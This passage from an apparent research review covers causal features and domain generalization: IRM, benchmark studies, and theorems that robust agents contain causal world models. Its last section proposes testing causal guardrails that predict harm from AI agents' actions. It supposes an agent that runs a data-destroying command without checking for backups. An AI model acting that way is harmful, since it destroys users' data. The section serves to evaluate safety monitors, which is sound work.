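IRM can still fail if it has too few environments. Suppose Y has another effect, W := Y + N_W, whose noise has variance 3 in the first environment and 1 in the second, while Z's noise has variance 1 in the first and 3 in the second. The average of Z and W then has noise variance (3 + 1)/4 = 1 in both. A predictor that combines this average with X has an error of 0.5 in both environments and incurs no penalty, so IRM selects it over one that uses only X. If both effects later reverse, the combined predictor's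 error rises to 3.5. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a linear setting, IRM can fail in this way unless there are more training environments than unstable features. They also showed that with nonlinear relationships it can fail badly in the case it was designed for, when the new conditions are very different from the old ones.

Tests on images were also disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and other specialised methods with plain training, which minimises the average error on all the training data. None consistently did better. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports a later comparison on artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs, in which plain training averaged 60.6% accuracy on the kind of image left out of training and IRM averaged 58.0%.

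Average accuracy may be the wrong measure for a method designed to limit worst-case error. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a method that separates causes of the target from its effects. On real datasets, the method's average accuracy was only competitive with that of other methods, but its accuracy in the worst domain was the highest of any method tested.

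### Causal features on real data

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the largest direct test of the claim. It covers 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from different domains. For each task, Nastl and Hardt used published research to pick out features that almost certainly affect the target, and a larger set that also includes "arguably causal" ones. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are racial groups. Education and past smoking count as causal, high blood pressure counts as an effect, and obesity counts as arguably causal because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain.

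In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in the new domain, within statistical error. They also tended to lose less accuracy when moved to that domain. In the five tasks with known effects of the target, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. However, models that used only the effects sometimes predicted extremely badly there.

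IRM and four other causal methods never outperformed standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Causal discovery algorithms rarely found any causes. PC found them in 4 of 14 tasks, FCI in 1 of 14 and invariant causal prediction in 1 of 6. PC also classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of their unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

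Part of the explanation is that the causal sets contained little information. The set for predicting deaths in hospital included 5 of 7,491 features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models using only causal features essentially predicted the more common outcome every time. Mistakes in classifying single features do not explain the results, because Nastl and Hardt also removed and added features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets per task. Some subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Those subsets left out the skill that the question tested, which is clearly a cause.

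Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that these datasets did not meet the conditions under which causal predictors should do better. In three tasks with especially large gaps between the causal and full models, many of the supposedly causal features were among those whose relationship with the target changed most between domains. These included place of birth and race in the income task. Many of the other features had a stable relationship with the target. In a simulation, the researchers reversed the sign of the non-causal relationships after training, and the causal predictor did better, as in the fifth row of the table above.

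They suggest that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that there were hidden confounders. The vitamin example shows how a confounder can have this effect. Among people who take the vitamin, 62% stay well when half the population is in robust health. In a region where only 20% are robust, the same mechanisms give

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50

The vitamin is a real cause and its effect has not changed, but a predictor that relies on it alone will be wrong in the new region.

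This reply is a better defense of the theory than of the practice. Nastl and Hardt had already said that their results contradict the idea that real tabular data meet the theory's assumptions, not the theory itself. If experts who consult the literature cannot pick out features with a stable relationship to the target, other users will probably struggle too. Nastl and Hardt also point out that using every feature is the right strategy when domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, because the best prediction for each kind of case is then the same in every domain.

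A small amount of data from the new domain can help to decide which features to trust. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study linear regression with a few labelled cases from the new domain and a list of candidate feature sets, at least one of which may be stable. They prove that the number of new cases needed to exploit the best candidate is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between that candidate and the others. In the three-variable example, Δ is 0.25 when the variance of N_Z rises to 2 and 2.5 when Z reverses, so the reversal would require about a tenth as many new cases. When Δ is too small for the available data, no method can reliably benefit from the causal knowledge.

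The kind of shift also affects how quickly models adapt when they are retrained. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares models of a cause and its effect that keep learning after an intervention, and shows that the causal model adapts much faster when the intervention is on the cause.

### What a robust agent must have learned

These experiments test particular ways of using causal knowledge. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) conclude that no system could do well under a wide range of shifts without such knowledge. They measure performance by regret, the difference between the average payoff of the best possible policy and that of the agent. If an agent has low regret under a large enough set of shifts, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment from the agent's choices alone.

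The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its mind. In the dangerous-drug example, 25% of patients would survive if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did. Let an agent bet on whether a random patient will survive, winning 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. We tell it that everyone now gets the drug, and that some outside intervention saves a randomly chosen share p of patients. The chance of survival is then

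p + (1 − p) × 0.25

This passes one half at p = 1/3, so an ideal agent switches its bet from death to survival there. If nobody gets the drug, it switches at p = 1/6. Someone who knows only these two switching points can calculate the survival rates of 25% with the drug and 40% without it, and conclude that the drug lowers survival. An agent that relied on the 74% survival rate among past patients who took the drug would bet on survival even at p = 0, and would lose three bets in four.

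We can learn less from an imperfect agent. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch at any point where the chance of survival is between 45% and 55%. Its choices then show only that the chance of survival is between 17% and 32% with the drug and between 33% and 45% without it. With slightly more regret, these ranges would overlap and we could no longer tell whether the drug was harmful. Richens and Everitt prove in general that the errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to regret when regret is small, and that weak causal relationships may be missing from it.

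By combining many such interventions, one can recover the graph and probabilities for everything that affects the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- the agent does well under interventions on every variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of these interventions;
- the variables include all common causes, and each has finitely many values;
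- the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff;
- the best decision depends on the state of the environment.

It also excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average. The agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that succeeds without being told must know at least as much.

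Under the theorem, the agent's policy, taken over all the shifts, contains the same information as a causal model. The agent need not contain a causal graph or reason with one, since a table listing the right decision for every shift would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem also does not show that ordinary training will produce an agent with such a policy. If the training data cannot distinguish X → Y from Y → X, no method can guarantee low regret under shifts where the difference matters.

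A prediction counts as a decision here, so the theorem also covers systems that never act on the world, provided they predict well under all these shifts. It does not apply to a predictor that is accurate only in familiar conditions. The theorem is neutral between explicit causal models and pure prediction, because a robust system of either kind must have the causal knowledge but could store it in a neural network's weights.

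### Agents that pursue many goals

Later results vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in a fixed environment that it can fully observe. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. To estimate the probability p that an action leads to a particular state, one can let the agent choose between trying the action n times with at most k successes and trying it n times with more than k successes. The value of k at which the agent's choice changes gives an estimate of p.

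If the agent achieves every goal of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the estimate of p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 1/2, the estimate from a perfect agent with goals of 51 steps has an error of at most 0.10. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best one needs goals of 101 steps for the same guarantee. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the estimates were still accurate on average. An agent that optimizes only for the next step need not have learned any of these probabilities.

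Several papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that agents can only partly observe. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of test goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told their task or environment, and finds that they must carry the information about the world in their memory. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension of Richens and Everitt's result to decisions that do affect the environment.

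The model one can extract from a general agent is weaker than an SCM. Like the world models LeCun favours, it only predicts the next state. If two parts of the state, X and Y, change at the same time, one can almost never tell from these predictions whether X affects Y or Y affects X. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

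### What would decide the matter for predicting harm

The theorems and the benchmarks are consistent because they concern different shifts. The theorems require good performance under every intervention, however large. The benchmarks use shifts that happened to occur, such as those between groups of patients, and these often left the useful correlations intact. Causal knowledge should help most when a shift is large and changes something other than the mechanism that produces the target.

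A guardrail could face this kind of shift. It would learn mainly from actions that people chose, then judge actions that an AI system proposes for different reasons. It also has to predict harm before it happens, so it cannot use the harm's effects as inputs, even though this kind of information improved accuracy in the benchmarks.

The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues does not guarantee accuracy under such shifts, because its standard is the posterior. They say a neural network's quick, direct answers may be brittle in unfamiliar conditions, and they expect explicit explanations to help. A test should therefore score the Predictor's answers with and without the Explainer.

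Computer administration would be a good setting, because researchers can run harmful commands on copies of machines. Suppose a command destroys data unless there is a backup. Engineers nearly always check first, so 99% of the machines they run it on have one, and the logs show losses in 1% of cases. The logs do not mention backups, but the manuals do. If only 40% of all machines have a backup, an AI agent that never checks will destroy data 60% of the time. An agent that behaves like the engineers in 90% of runs and never checks in the rest will do so in

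0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%

of runs. Researchers could vary the size of the shift by changing how often the agent checks. They could also change the command itself, which would test whether a causal model misleads when the mechanism that produces the harm is different.

To test the designers' claim that causal models predict better when conditions change, researchers would give the same logs, manuals and computing power to a plain predictor and to a system that averages over causal models, and tell both how the agent chooses its actions. The test should compare how many harmful actions each system lets through when both block the same share of safe ones, with separate results for each kind and size of shift. If the causal system's advantage grew as the agent behaved less like the engineers, and appeared across many different commands, that would be strong evidence for the claim. If the plain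 predictor did equally well, accuracy under new conditions would not be a reason to prefer explicit causal models.
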